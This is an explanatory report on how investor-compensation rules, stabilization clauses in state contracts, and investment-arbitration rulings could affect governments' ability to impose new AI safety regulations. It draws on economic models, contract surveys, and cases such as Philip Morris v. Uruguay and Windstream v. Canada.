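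Tribunals' mistakes can also discourage regulation. In Janeba's model, the company and the government know whether the law entitles the company to compensation, but the court may get it wrong. Suppose the company is entitled to nothing, but there is a 0.3 chance that the court will award it 150 by mistake. The claim is worth 45 on average, so the company will sue if litigation costs less than that. A government that expects the lawsuit may then abandon a rule that would have prevented harm of 40. Janeba finds this chill only when courts are moderately reliable and litigation is cheap. If courts are very reliable, companies do not bring unfounded claims. Errors can also favour the state, which may refuse to pay compensation it owes and hope to win in court.

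In both models, what is good for the host country can differ from what is good for the world or for the two treaty countries together. If the government abandons a rule that would prevent harm of 40 but destroy earnings of 150, the host's residents lose but the two countries combined gain. Janeba finds no underregulation from the world's point of view. Horn and Tangerås find none from the two countries' joint point of view under a well-designed treaty, though they accept that any such treaty attracts investment by making the host regulate less than it would like. These findings are reassuring only if one accepts that a dollar of foreign profit offsets a dollar of harm to residents, which people who think safety should take priority over profit will not.

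### Designing a treaty around the problem

Full compensation therefore encourages the company to build too much, while no compensation encourages the state to regulate too readily. Kaplow compares this with accidents that both the injurer and the victim could have prevented. If a rule makes one of them pay for everything, the other has no reason to be careful.

One solution is a carve-out, which makes compensation depend on how serious the harm is. The state pays the full 150 if it closes the deployment to prevent harm below a threshold, and nothing if the harm is above it. With a threshold of 150, a government that discovers harm of 100 will let the deployment continue, and one that discovers harm of 200 will close it without paying. The company bears the cost of justified closures, so it has no reason to build the deployment with a 0.4 risk.

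Horn and Tangerås prove that, under certain conditions on firms' profits, a scheme of this kind can make both investment and regulation efficient. Their threshold can be higher than the one in the example, in which case the state also pays for some justified closures. These payments subsidize investment, which can be worthwhile if the project brings jobs or skills whose value the company ignores. An award against a state therefore does not prove that its rule was unjustified or that the investor abused the system.

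Compensation should not exceed lost profits, because overpayment can reward a company for choosing a more dangerous technology. Suppose that a deployment costs 100 and brings in 150 if it stays open, and that the state would pay 200 for closing it. A version with no risk of closure would earn the company 50 after costs, while a version with a 0.4 risk would earn an average of 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 200 − 100 = 70.

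The case for a carve-out is especially strong when nobody knows before the investment how harmful a project will be. Aisbett, Karp and McAusland (2010), in *Compensation for Indirect Expropriation in International Investment Agreements*, studied treaties that combine compensation with national treatment, the duty to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones. They found that the combination can leave the host country worse off and make it less willing to admit investment. A carve-out for police powers, meaning regulation for public welfare, can benefit both sides and increase foreign investment, because a country that knows it can act against a dangerous project has less reason to refuse it.

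In a companion paper, *Police Powers, Regulatory Takings and the Efficient Compensation of Domestic and Foreign Investors* (2010), Aisbett and colleagues warn that full compensation can draw too many firms into risky industries. They show that a carve-out reduces this implicit subsidy. In *The Global Fifth Amendment* (2003), the legal scholars Been and Beauvais add that broad international compensation rules give foreign investors an advantage over domestic firms. A foreign AI developer might then be compensated for a safety rule that its local competitor must follow at its own expense.

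Horn and Tangerås show that tribunals need not apply the threshold correctly in every case, as long as they reliably recognise measures against harms too small to justify regulation. This is easier when a factory pollutes, because experts can measure its emissions, than when a regulator restricts an AI model over a danger that has not yet caused an accident. If tribunals demanded proof of actual harm, governments would have to wait for an accident before regulating or risk having to pay compensation.

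### When it is efficient to exempt existing systems

Apart from hold-up, a government may also want to exempt existing systems because replacing a working safety measure can cost more than the improvement is worth. Shavell (2008) analyses this in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, using a two-period model. Companies take precautions in the first period, before anyone knows exactly how much harm an accident would cause, and learn this before the second.

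In his example, a company has already bought a safety device that leaves a 7% risk of an accident. An accident turns out to cause $700,000 in harm. A better device costs $20,000 and reduces the risk to 5%. Keeping the old device costs society 7% of $700,000, or $49,000, in expected harm. Replacing it costs $20,000 plus 5% of $700,000, or $55,000 in total, so the company should keep the old one. A new company should still install the better device, because it doesn't already have the old one.

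The answer changes if the danger is greater than expected. If the harm is $900,000 and a $22,000 device reduces the risk to 4%, the expected cost is $63,000 for keeping the old device and $58,000 for replacing it. The state should then require every company to upgrade. The old device's upkeep costs and resale value weaken the case for an exemption, while the costs of removing it and interrupting production strengthen that case.

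The model supports exemptions only for durable precautions. If a precaution requires fresh effort in each period, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, past effort does not reduce the effort needed later, and Shavell concludes that every company should follow the new rule. Many AI safety measures require this repeated effort, including human review, monitoring for misuse and repeated testing. A data centre's fire protection and the physical separation of its networks are more durable. The theory therefore supports exempting parts of a building more strongly than exempting the AI model or service that runs in it.

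Many AI systems also entered use before any safety standard existed. If a company has taken no precaution, a new one brings its full benefit rather than a small improvement over an earlier one. Shavell finds that an exemption can then be efficient only if adding the precaution to an existing system is particularly expensive. That reason may disappear when the company modifies the system anyway. A factory can replace a safety device cheaply while closed for renovation, and an AI developer can likewise add safeguards while retraining or replacing a model. An exemption that continued through every update would have little economic justification.

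### The value of waiting

Postponing an irreversible investment can be worthwhile when knowledge of a risk is growing quickly. Economists call the benefit of postponing the option value of waiting. For example, building the deployment with a 0.4 chance of a justified closure now has an expected value of −10. If researchers will know within a year whether it is safe, the company can wait and build only if it is. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 = +30, before subtracting the cost of delay.

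Waiting can be worthwhile even for a good project. With a closure risk of 0.1 and no opportunism, building now is worth 35, whereas waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. But if the delay reduced later earnings by 20, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and the company should build at once. A delay also harms the public if, for example, patients have to wait for a useful diagnostic system.

Full compensation removes the company's reason to wait, because it can build immediately and be sure of 50. The government also has an option to wait, which it gives up if it promises too early. If it promises full compensation now to the project with a 0.4 risk, it expects to pay 60. If it waits a year, it can refuse the promise to a dangerous system and give it to a safe one at no expected cost. A thirty-year promise made while researchers are still discovering basic risks is therefore more expensive than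 the same promise about a familiar technology.

But waiting helps only if people can learn whether the system is safe without deploying it. Some faults appear only when real users try a system, so a small trial can be better than either full deployment or delay. If a trial costs 10 and reveals whether the system is safe, its expected value is 0.6 × 50 − 10 = +20. Uncertainty about AI also doesn't end on a particular date, as it does in these economic models. Developers keep changing their systems, and a test of this year's system may provide little information about next year's.

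### How well the assumptions fit AI

The hold-up argument is strongest for assets that a company cannot move and that take decades to pay for themselves, such as a data centre's building and grid connection. Chips lose their value sooner, and a company can move or sell them. A model may be replaced within months. If the deployment in the example earned 75 a year for two years, the company would recover its 100 early in the second year. A thirty-year promise would then mostly protect systems that the company had not yet built, and it could take the safety rules then in force into account when planning them.

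The example also assumes that closure happens before the company has earned anything. If the government closed the deployment halfway through, after the company had earned 75, a project with a 0.4 risk would have an expected value to the company of 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 75 − 100 = +20. The company would build it even without compensation, although the public might suffer serious harm before the closure. For AI systems that pay for themselves quickly, the threat of closure may therefore be too weak to discourage dangerous projects, and liability for past harm becomes more important.

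Harm beyond the host state is a more serious problem for the models' reassuring conclusions. Horn and Tangerås count only the interests of the host country and the investors' country, so their finding that a well-designed treaty causes no joint underregulation does not cover people elsewhere. If an AI model running in one country helps criminals attack hospitals in twenty others, neither government that signed the treaty has enough reason to consider most of the damage. A duty to compensate investors then gives the host a further reason not to act.

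Finally, AI developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do. The carve-out that Aisbett and colleagues designed works even if only the regulator knows the benefits of regulation, but with AI the company more often has the better information. Kaplow mentions a similar problem with insurance, where firms tend to know more than insurers about the hidden dangers of their own products.

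Suppose a government believes the safety risk is 0.1, but the developer knows it is 0.4. If the government offers compensation for every closure, it expects to pay 15, but the true expected cost is 60. The developer gains 50 by accepting and has no reason to correct the mistake. If the government instead promises to compensate only opportunistic changes, the developer expects to lose 10 and declines, while a developer whose system has a risk of 0.1 still expects to gain 35. The narrower promise discourages the more dangerous project even though the government cannot tell the two apart.

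## What stabilization clauses say: surveys of contract texts

Economic theory favours protecting companies from opportunistic governments but having companies bear the cost of justified safety rules. Lawyers have seldom written contracts that way. Among the contracts collected for Shemberg's *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights*, most of those from outside rich countries protect the investor from good-faith rules as well as arbitrary ones.

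### From frozen law to financial balance

Oil companies first used stabilization clauses to stop governments from cancelling or rewriting their concessions. Iran's 1933 agreement with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company had a sixty-year term and barred the government from annulling it or changing its terms by legislation, but Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. In the 1960s and 1970s, many other governments took over foreign oil and mining projects, and companies wanted the clauses largely to protect against nationalisation.

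Many governments have no power under their own law to promise to freeze it. Lawyers whom Shemberg interviewed gave this as their reason for abandoning freezing clauses. The usual replacement is the economic equilibrium clause, which leaves the legislature free to act. Thomas Wälde and George Ndi, two legal scholars whom Shemberg quotes, noticed that renegotiation clauses had originally given governments a way to ask for changes but had come to work like the old stabilization clauses, because they obliged the state to restore the original balance.

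The clauses also came to cover more kinds of law. Wälde and Ndi wrote in 1996 that environmental restrictions had become the main political risk for new resource and energy projects in Western countries. A company with that experience had good reason to ask a poorer country for protection before signing, when the company's bargaining position was strongest. An AI developer that has watched the rules change in Brussels and Washington has a similar reason to ask for protection when it negotiates with a government eager for its first large data centre.

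### One safety rule under different clauses

Suppose a company has a twenty-year contract to run an AI system that controls signals and train spacing on a national railway. In the fifth year, researchers find that such systems can misjudge distances when several sensors fail together. Parliament then requires every operator, foreign or domestic, to install and staff an independent system that can stop the trains. Complying will cost the company $40 million over the rest of the contract.

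| Clause | Must the company comply? | Company pays ($ million) | State pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 40 | 0 |
| Full freezing | It can argue that it need not | 0 | 0 if it accepts the exemption; up to 40 if it insists on the rule |
| Freezing of tax law only | Yes | 40 | 0 |
| Full economic equilibrium | Yes | 0 | 40 |
| Hybrid | Not if the state grants an exemption | 0 | 0 with an exemption; 40 without |
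| Economic equilibrium, first 10 excluded | Yes | 10 | 30 |
| Economic equilibrium, discriminatory laws only | Yes | 40 | 0 |

Where the company is exempt, nobody pays the 40 million, but passengers travel on trains without the backup system.

The result also depends on how the clause is drafted. In the table, the company bears losses up to the threshold, like the excess on an insurance policy. If the threshold only triggered compensation, a loss of 40 million would entitle the company to the full 40 million, and a loss of 9 million to nothing. Some clauses also require the company to keep its costs down. Under a full equilibrium clause with that requirement, the state would owe 25 million if a simpler device at that price satisfied the new rule.

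Instead of paying cash, the state could let the company raise its charges, which might mean higher fares. It could also extend the contract. If the company earned $8 million a year from it, five more years would cover the compensation, ignoring interest. Shemberg reasons that an extension interferes less with regulation than a cash payment does, which is plausible for a toll road. With an AI system, though, an extension would tie the railway to the same supplier for five more years, and any safety rule adopted in that time could lead to another claim.

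One Latin American transport contract in Shemberg's collection is much narrower. It helps the company only if a new law is onerous and highly unusual in the industry internationally, substantially prevents the company from carrying on a significant part of its business, and leaves it unable to pay its senior debt, the loans that rank first for repayment. If other countries already required a backup system, the railway operator would get nothing. If the rule met all the conditions and left the operator $12 million short on its senior debt payments, the state would owe it that amount.

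### Shemberg's survey

Shemberg studied 76 signed contracts and 12 model contracts, which governments use as opening drafts in negotiations. Nearly all dated from the 1990s and 2000s. To protect their clients, law firms sent her only the stabilization, governing-law and dispute clauses, with each contract's region, industry and decade. One campaign organisation offered 25 contracts from a single country and industry, and she used only one, chosen at random, so that they would not dominate the sample. She coded all the clauses herself, without a formal check by a second reader.

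The table counts the signed contracts. "OECD" here means the developed economies in the sample.

| Region | Freezing | Full equilibrium | Limited equilibrium | Hybrid | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Eastern and Southern Europe, Central Asia | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| South Asia | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
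| East Asia and Pacific | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| OECD | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 12 | 27 | 28 | 6 | 3 | 76 |

Six of the twelve freezing clauses covered every kind of law, and five of those six were in mining contracts. Four of the other six froze only fiscal terms. Freezing was less common than either kind of equilibrium clause, but it had not disappeared, contrary to what many practitioners believed.

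Stabilization clauses matter most for safety policy when they could apply to general rules that protect people. Outside the OECD, six full freezing clauses and 25 full equilibrium clauses covered all laws. Of the 22 limited equilibrium clauses, three covered only fiscal matters and two covered only discriminatory or arbitrary measures, so the other 17 could apply to at least some general social or environmental laws. Even without counting the hybrids, at least 48 of the 68 contracts from outside the OECD therefore gave the investor an argument for exemption or compensation when such a law changed.

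The OECD clauses mostly compensated investors for discriminatory laws and left them to pay for general ones. One rail contract expressly excluded rail safety laws from compensation, so under that contract the railway operator in the example would have had to pay the whole 40 million. The British government's model contract went further and made companies pay for foreseeable laws, including those that were only drafts when the contract was signed. Its drafters reasoned that many public authorities, especially local ones, have little influence over legislation, and that businesses have usually managed legal change well.

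Elsewhere, Shemberg found some very broad promises. A metals smelter had a freezing clause that covered all laws for fifty years, and the investor could extend it by another fifty. A South Asian road contract protected the company even from laws already passed but not yet in force. A Latin American power company's contract, renewed in 2005, kept the environmental baseline from the original contract about ten years earlier, so the company could claim for the cost of meeting standards that had been in place for years. An AI supplier that renewed a contract on similar terms could charge the state for safety practices that its competitors had long since adopted.

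One hybrid clause from the Middle East and North Africa would suit AI better. It excludes new laws that implement international standards, or that set technical, environmental or security standards "in adapting to scientific or technical progress". The railway rule would probably qualify, because it responds to a research finding.

Equilibrium clauses also had safeguards that the freezing and hybrid clauses lacked. More than a quarter of the equilibrium contracts gave the state a share of the gain when a new law saved the company money. About 37% of the equilibrium contracts and models required the company to limit its costs, and 28% of those with a negotiation procedure let an independent expert or regulator verify the costs. An expert would be particularly useful for AI, because a supplier can easily present ordinary software development costs as the cost of complying with a safety rule.

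OECD countries differ greatly from the rest, but the survey cannot show why. Only eight signed contracts came from OECD countries, and none of them concerned mining or oil, where freezing clauses were most common. Shemberg compared the clauses with countries' credit ratings and found that perceived risk might explain the extremes, sub-Saharan Africa and the OECD, but not the variation in between. Some lawyers she interviewed suggested that negotiators' training and skill also mattered. If so, a government might accept a broad stabilization clause in an AI contract because its officials are unfamiliar with narrower ones.

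### What contract texts cannot show

Shemberg found no reported case in which an investor had enforced an equilibrium or hybrid clause, and a 2006 study for the Association of International Petroleum Negotiators, an industry body, had found no recent reported contract cases on any stabilization clauses. The clauses may still have affected what investors did. One lawyer who represents investors told Shemberg that her clients often relied on them informally and kept following the law as it stood when the contract took effect. If the regulator does not notice or object, no dispute arises and no record appears.

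The wording is also a poor guide to how long a contract will last. Around the time of Shemberg's study, the Democratic Republic of Congo reviewed 38 mining contracts. According to an unofficial account she cites, the reviewers found none fit to continue unchanged, marked 23 for further examination and recommended cancelling 15. In Liberia, a new government renegotiated the steel company Mittal's 2005 mining agreement and narrowed its stabilization clauses.

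Shemberg's sample was not random, and she did not interview government officials. Mining and petroleum contracts have become easier to study since 2008. Countries in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets disclosure standards for those sectors, must publish contracts they sign from 2021 on, and the online repository ResourceContracts holds thousands of documents. No comparable requirement covers AI contracts, so a survey of them would depend, as Shemberg's did, on what companies and their lawyers were willing to release.

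### The Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline

The best-documented dispute about the wording of a clause concerns an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey, built by a consortium led by BP. Baku Ceyhan Campaign's *Statement in response to the BTC Human Rights Undertaking* (2003) describes the treaty between the three states and the consortium's private contract with each government. The Turkish contract was to last forty years. The campaign, a coalition of critics, said Turkey had to compensate the consortium if new tax, health, safety or environmental laws upset the project's "economic equilibrium", and could end the contract only in extraordinary circumstances.

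Shemberg classed the original clause as a hybrid and noted that it drew no distinction between general laws and discriminatory ones.

Unusually, BP published the contracts, which allowed outsiders to criticise them. In 2003, Amnesty International's *Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan Pipeline Project Puts Human Rights on the Line* objected that Turkey had a duty to protect human rights but a financial disincentive to do so. Amnesty asked for a clause stating that nothing in the contract would make it harder for Turkey to meet its human rights obligations. Its concern was possible future regulatory chill, since Turkey had not yet dropped any particular law.

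The consortium responded by signing a joint statement with the three governments in May 2003 and issuing a Human Rights Undertaking that September, according to *BTC legal agreements* by The Corner House, a British campaign group. *The BTC Pipeline Case Study* (Smith, 2004) reports that the undertaking followed talks with Amnesty and was a deed poll, a document that legally binds the party that signs it. Amnesty welcomed the commitment but did not endorse the project, which other groups continued to oppose.

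The consortium made two main promises in the undertaking. First, it would not argue that the contracts exempted it from evolving domestic standards on human rights, health, safety and the environment, as long as these were no stricter than the highest of European Union, World Bank and relevant treaty standards. Second, it would not seek compensation for measures that a government reasonably needed to take to fulfil its treaties on human rights, labour, health, safety or the environment.

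The companies behind a parallel gas pipeline gave a similar undertaking in 2005. The original Georgian contract for that pipeline had required Georgia to pay compensation for changes in labour law, even those that only matched European standards, until 2016 or until it became a candidate for EU membership, whichever came later. Georgia became a candidate in December 2023, so without the undertaking it could have been liable for almost two decades for adopting European labour rules.

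Under terms like these, the railway operator would have to pay the $40 million itself if EU law already required a backup system. But if the host country was the first to act on the research, its rule would be stricter than the European one and the operator might still have a claim. This limitation is modest for pipelines, since European standards are old and detailed, but it could matter a great deal for AI, because the country that first discovers a fault may need to act before an international standard exists. The second promise might not help in that case, since it covers only measures that a treaty reasonably requires. Shemberg did not know of any court or tribunal that had tested the undertaking.

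### How tribunals interpret stability promises

Kuwait granted the American company Aminoil a sixty-year oil concession in 1948 and promised not to annul it by legislation, but ended it by decree in 1977. In *Aminoil v. Kuwait* (1982), the tribunal held that the promise's general wording did not rule out nationalisation. A state could give up the power to nationalise, but this would be a particularly serious undertaking that the contract had to spell out, and one would expect it to cover only a relatively limited period. Kuwait still had to pay about $180 million, including interest and an allowance for inflation. By analogy, a state could argue that a general thirty-year promise of stability does not prevent it from banning a dangerous type of AI, although it might have to pay compensation.

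In *Duke Energy v. Peru* (2008), a different tribunal read a promise more generously to the investor. Peru had guaranteed stable taxes, and its tax authority later reassessed a power company in which Duke had invested. The tribunal held that the guarantee covered both the text of the tax law and any settled interpretation of it, and awarded about $18 million plus interest. Where there was no settled interpretation, an investor would have to show that the authority had applied the law in a patently unreasonable or arbitrary way. This reading could matter for AI even if parliament never changed the law. Suppose a statute requires "adequate testing" and the regulator accepts companies' internal tests for years, then demands outside testers. A company whose stability promise covers safety law could argue that the regulator has broken that promise.

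The most recent of the three disputes is about which investment the state had promised to protect. Sociedad Minera Cerro Verde, a Peruvian copper company now controlled by the American firm Freeport-McMoRan, signed a stability agreement with Peru in 1998. The agreement referred to a leaching project, which uses chemicals to extract copper from ore. In 2004 Peru adopted a mining royalty law, and the company decided to build a concentrator, a plant for a different type of ore, at the same mine for about $850 million. Peru charged royalties on the ore processed in the new plant, and Freeport claimed at least $942 million.

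In ICSID's *Freeport-McMoran Inc. v. Republic of Peru* (2024), a majority of the tribunal rejected the claim, holding that the agreement protected only the project in the feasibility study on which it was based. The company's own documents counted against it, because in 2004 its managers had prepared presentations asking for an addendum to cover the concentrator, which suggested that they doubted whether the agreement already did. A senior mining official had assured them that it did and that they did not need to ask in writing. The majority also upheld new taxes on the leaching operation, because the company had not kept separate accounts for its protected and unprotected activities.

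Guido Santiago Tawil, the arbitrator appointed by Freeport, dissented. He thought the agreement covered the whole mining concession and every investment the company made in it during the agreement's term, and that "leaching project" was just a label. A domestic judgment supported Peru's position, and Republic of Peru's *Respondent's Rejoinder on the Merits and Reply on Jurisdiction* (2022) pointed out that the dispute had already reached the country's Supreme Court.

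The award may not settle the dispute. Freeport applied for annulment, but ICSID's *Decision on the Applicant's Request for Reconsideration* (2026) recounts that the committee suspended that case in April 2026 until Peru's separate request for an interpretation of the award is decided. Mealey's *ICSID Committee Pauses Review Of Award Denying Peruvian Mining Claims* (2026) reported that the committee then refused to lift the suspension. Freeport was still contesting Peru's request in July, when it filed its *Rejoinder on the Application for Interpretation* (2026).

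The disagreement at Cerro Verde would arise more often with AI, because developers replace models every few months. Suppose a stability agreement covers safety law and describes a data centre that runs a medical AI service. Under the majority's approach, the agreement might protect only the system in the original plan, so a much more capable successor would have to meet current rules. Under Tawil's approach, it could protect every model the company installed at the site until the agreement expired. The accounting point would also apply, because a company that ran protected and unprotected models on the same chips would need to record which costs belonged to which.

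### Whether the clauses attract investment

Investors and lenders defend the clauses on practical grounds. Some of the people Shemberg interviewed believed that without such clauses, foreign investment would be impossible in many parts of the world. They gave the example of a law requiring advanced pollution controls, which could ruin a plant built with older technology. Lenders worry most when a loan is "non-recourse", meaning they can be repaid only from the project's revenue. The danger is also greater where the state sets the price of the service, because the company cannot raise it to cover the cost of a new rule.

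These arguments are stronger for a power station than for most AI services. A hospital's AI supplier can often spread the cost of a safety improvement over customers in many countries, and it will probably have to update its software anyway. A data centre financed by a non-recourse loan is more like the power station, but the rules most likely to bankrupt it concern electricity and tax.

In IISD's *Stabilization in investment contracts*, the lawyer Howard Mann argues that many clauses are simply a way for investors to raise their profits. He infers this partly from Shemberg's data, in which clauses differed widely between countries in similar political circumstances and even between contracts within one country. He suggests that the pattern would be more regular if investors needed the clauses. This inference is weak, because projects within one country can carry very different risks. His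 argument about incentives is better. Good business practice requires a company to plan for safety improvements throughout a project, but a company with a broad clause can save money by waiting until the law requires them and then making the state pay.

Mann also doubts that equilibrium clauses are much less restrictive than freezing clauses, since most governments cannot afford to pay foreign companies to obey the law. He cites a 2009 report by the Commonwealth Secretariat and the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry body. The report questioned whether the clauses produce stability. When a contract leaves no room for adjustment, political leaders may review or cancel it instead.

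There is little good evidence on whether the clauses attract additional investment. Wong and Ali found the research on stability promises in legislation generally inconclusive, and contract clauses are harder to study because so many are secret. Shemberg's sample cannot answer the question because it includes only signed contracts, which leaves out projects that failed for lack of a clause. Comparing countries could also mislead. If risky countries offer the broadest clauses and receive the least investment, the clauses will appear to repel investors even if they attract some.

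The Cerro Verde case offers rare evidence of how one company decided to invest, and it shows that a company may describe a written guarantee as essential and then invest without one. In August 2004 its managers told the mining ministry that they needed certainty about the stability agreement before investing more than $800 million. They never got the addendum they had requested, but they built the concentrator anyway. The ICSID tribunal concluded that the company and its then parent, Phelps Dodge, had taken into account the risk that the agreement would not apply. The case does not prove that the promise was irrelevant, because the managers had an official's oral assurance and their main financial projections assumed that the agreement would cover the new plant.

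## What arbitration tribunals have decided about changes in safety rules

Investors sue under treaties more often than under contracts such as Peru's stability agreements. Of the cases ICSID registered in 2025, 58% were brought under a bilateral investment treaty and 15% under a contract with the state. Treaty disputes over health, safety and environmental rules are the best guide to how a tribunal might treat a new AI safety rule.

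### Claims, outcomes and awards

Iberrakene and colleagues counted 1,325 claims from 1987 to 2023, about 80% of them against emerging and developing economies. The total had reached 1,463 by the end of 2025, according to the UN trade and development body UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026*. The table shows how concluded cases ended. The figures for the two groups of countries exclude discontinued cases.

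| Outcome | Advanced economies, 1987–2023 | Emerging and developing economies, 1987–2023 | All countries, 1987–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State won | 53.8% | 40.5% | 38% |
| Investor won | 30.3% | 34.2% | 29% with damages, 3% without |
| Settled | 15.9% | 25.3% | 17% |
| Discontinued | – | – | 13% |

Advanced economies won about 64% of their cases that ended in a ruling, and emerging economies won about 54%. Emerging economies also settle more often, and a state that settles usually pays something.

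Successful investors received an average of $113 million from advanced economies and $285 million from emerging ones. The second figure excludes *Hulley v. Russia* (2014), in which a tribunal ordered Russia to pay $40 billion over the nationalisation of the oil company Yukos. Including that award raises the average to $453 million, so averages are a poor guide to a typical case. UNCTAD's *Energy supply and extractives* (2025) found that successful investors received $230 million on average between 2015 and 2024, more than double the earlier average, and interest can add substantially to that. The average claim was for $982 million.

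These figures do not measure how often a new safety rule leads to an award. They cover disputes of every kind, including seized oilfields and cancelled licences, and companies rarely sue unless they expect to gain more than the case costs. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 safety rules, and companies challenge ten and win three times. Companies then win 30% of the cases, but only 0.3% of the rules lead to an award. Neither percentage includes draft rules that governments dropped because they feared a claim.

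UNCTAD's count of claims is incomplete because it leaves out cases that rest only on a contract or a national investment law, and because the parties keep some treaty cases secret for years. UNCTAD (2025) reported that its original annual totals for 2015 to 2022 had since risen by about 20% as previously unknown cases became public. Most settlements are confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a government agreed to soften its rule.

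### How a tribunal tests a new rule

Suppose a foreign company runs an AI system that reads X-rays in a country's clinics without a doctor checking the results. Researchers discover that such systems miss some tumours, and the government requires a doctor to check every scan. The company claims that the rule is an indirect expropriation and breaches the obligation of fair and equitable treatment.

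The tribunal would probably begin an expropriation claim by asking how much of the investment's value is left. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a dispute about cigarette packaging, the tribunal held that there is no expropriation as long as sufficient value remains. Philip Morris had conceded that its Uruguayan subsidiary had grown more profitable since 2011 and argued only that it would have earned more without the new rules. The X-ray company would lose on the same reasoning if it could pay for the doctors and still run a worthwhile business. If the government banned the system outright, the company might have nothing left to sell, and the result would depend on the police powers doctrine.

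The award, published by ICSID, lists proportionality among the doctrine's usual conditions, alongside good faith, a public-welfare purpose and non-discrimination. Proportionality means weighing the burden on the investor against the public interest. The tribunal in *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) treated the size of the investor's loss as a key factor, so a ban would need a better justification than a duty to check scans. A Harvard draft convention set out a version of the doctrine in 1961, but the Uruguay tribunal saw no consistent trend in favour of it until after 2000.

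Fair and equitable treatment protects investors against much smaller losses. Tribunals ask what the state promised and what a careful investor would have foreseen. In the Uruguay case, the tribunal held that changes to general legislation do not breach the standard if they serve the public interest and stay within an "acceptable margin of change". Since the harm from smoking was widely known, Philip Morris could have expected only progressively stricter rules. A company that invests in unsupervised X-ray reading today can hardly expect to avoid new regulation either. Its claim would be much stronger if the health minister had promised in writing that no doctor would have to check the scans.

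The tribunal also asks whether the rule is arbitrary. The majority in the Uruguay case looked only for a manifest lack of reasons, because it thought governments should decide how to protect public health. Other arbitrators examine a government's reasons more closely. Tribunals do not have to follow one another's decisions, so the X-ray company's chances would depend partly on which arbitrators heard the case.

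### Rules that tribunals upheld

In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian methanol producer claimed about $970 million because California had banned MTBE, a petrol additive made from methanol. MTBE had leaked into groundwater, and a University of California study had advised the state to phase it out. Methanex disputed the science and blamed leaking storage tanks. The tribunal accepted the study as serious scientific work. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation, enacted for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. Methanex received nothing and had to pay about $4 million towards the costs of the case.

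*Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) concerned lindane, an insecticide that farmers used to treat seeds. Canada's pesticide regulator prohibited its sale after reviewing the risks to workers. The American manufacturer argued that the review was flawed, and an independent board recommended a second review, which the regulator carried out. The arbitrators awarded the manufacturer no damages. They declined to decide whether the regulator's science was correct, but found that the regulator had acted within its mandate, without discrimination, and because of growing awareness of lindane's danger to health and the environment.

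Uruguay's rules were milder, since they left cigarettes on sale. One rule allowed only a single variant of each brand, which forced Philip Morris to withdraw seven of its thirteen products. The other enlarged the health warnings from 50% to 80% of the packet. The company sought repeal of the rules and about $25 million in compensation, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016). The tribunal dismissed every claim and ordered the company to pay all the arbitration costs and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses.

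Nobody could show how much either rule had reduced smoking, because Uruguay had introduced several measures together. The tribunal considered it enough that the rules were meant to reduce smoking and could help do so. It relied heavily on submissions from the World Health Organization and its regional office for the Americas, and on the WHO's tobacco treaty. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018) infers that a state need not produce its own evidence where international evidence already exists, but doubts that tribunals would defer as much where the science is less clear and there is no such treaty.

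The case gives that doubt some support. Born (2016), in *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion*, agreed with almost all the tribunal's conclusions but thought the single-variant rule was arbitrary and disproportionate. The tobacco treaty did not require or contemplate the rule, and he saw no logical connection between the rule and its purpose. A country that invents its own safeguard for AI would be in a similar position. Uruguay won on this point, but only by two votes to one.

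### Claims that investors won

Ontario lost a case over a precaution that the tribunal considered lawful. In August 2010 the province's power authority signed a contract with Windstream, an American company, to buy electricity at a fixed price for twenty years from 130 wind turbines in Lake Ontario. The province was then still reviewing its rules for offshore wind, and had proposed keeping turbines at least five kilometres from shore. In February 2011 it suspended all offshore wind development until it had completed the necessary research, saying that it lacked the science to set a suitable distance. It did not say that the turbines were dangerous.

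In the award, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the arbitrators described the province's motives as mixed. Electricity prices and an approaching election had also influenced the decision, but the arbitrators could not find that these were the main reasons. They concluded that neither the moratorium nor the process leading to it breached the treaty.

The breach came afterwards. Many of the planned studies never took place, some for lack of money, and Canada's lawyers confirmed at the hearing that Ontario would do no more. Because either side could terminate the contract after 24 months of delay, Windstream could no longer finance the project by May 2012. The tribunal held that Ontario should have either completed the research and revived the contract or excluded offshore wind altogether and ended the contract lawfully. Windstream had claimed about CAD 475 million. It received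 CAD 25.2 million in damages and CAD 2.9 million in costs, which the province paid in full by March 2017, according to the Government of Canada's NAFTA case summary.

The moratorium continued, and in February 2020 the power authority's successor terminated the contract. Windstream sued again for roughly CAD 300 million. Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026) reports that the new tribunal considered both sides bound by the first tribunal's findings of fact, found no further breach and awarded nothing more.

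In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), the tribunal found that Peru had indirectly expropriated a Canadian company's silver project. Peru had authorised the company in 2007 to own and operate silver concessions near the Bolivian border. Local communities feared for their land and culture, and some protests became violent. In June 2011 the government revoked the authorisation by decree, which ended the project. IISD's *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2018) reports that officials met to discuss the matter without inviting the company, and that Peru did not produce in the arbitration the evidence on which it had based the decree. The tribunal therefore could not assess whether the revocation was reasonable.

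Peru invoked its police powers, but the free trade agreement contained a list of exceptions, including measures necessary to protect health and the environment. The tribunal decided that this list was complete, so Peru could not rely on the broader police powers doctrine. The exceptions did not help Peru either, because the decree mentioned none of the listed reasons. In the Uruguay case, the expropriation clause did not mention police powers, but the tribunal applied the doctrine from general international law. A clause that the drafters presumably meant to protect regulation can therefore limit it.

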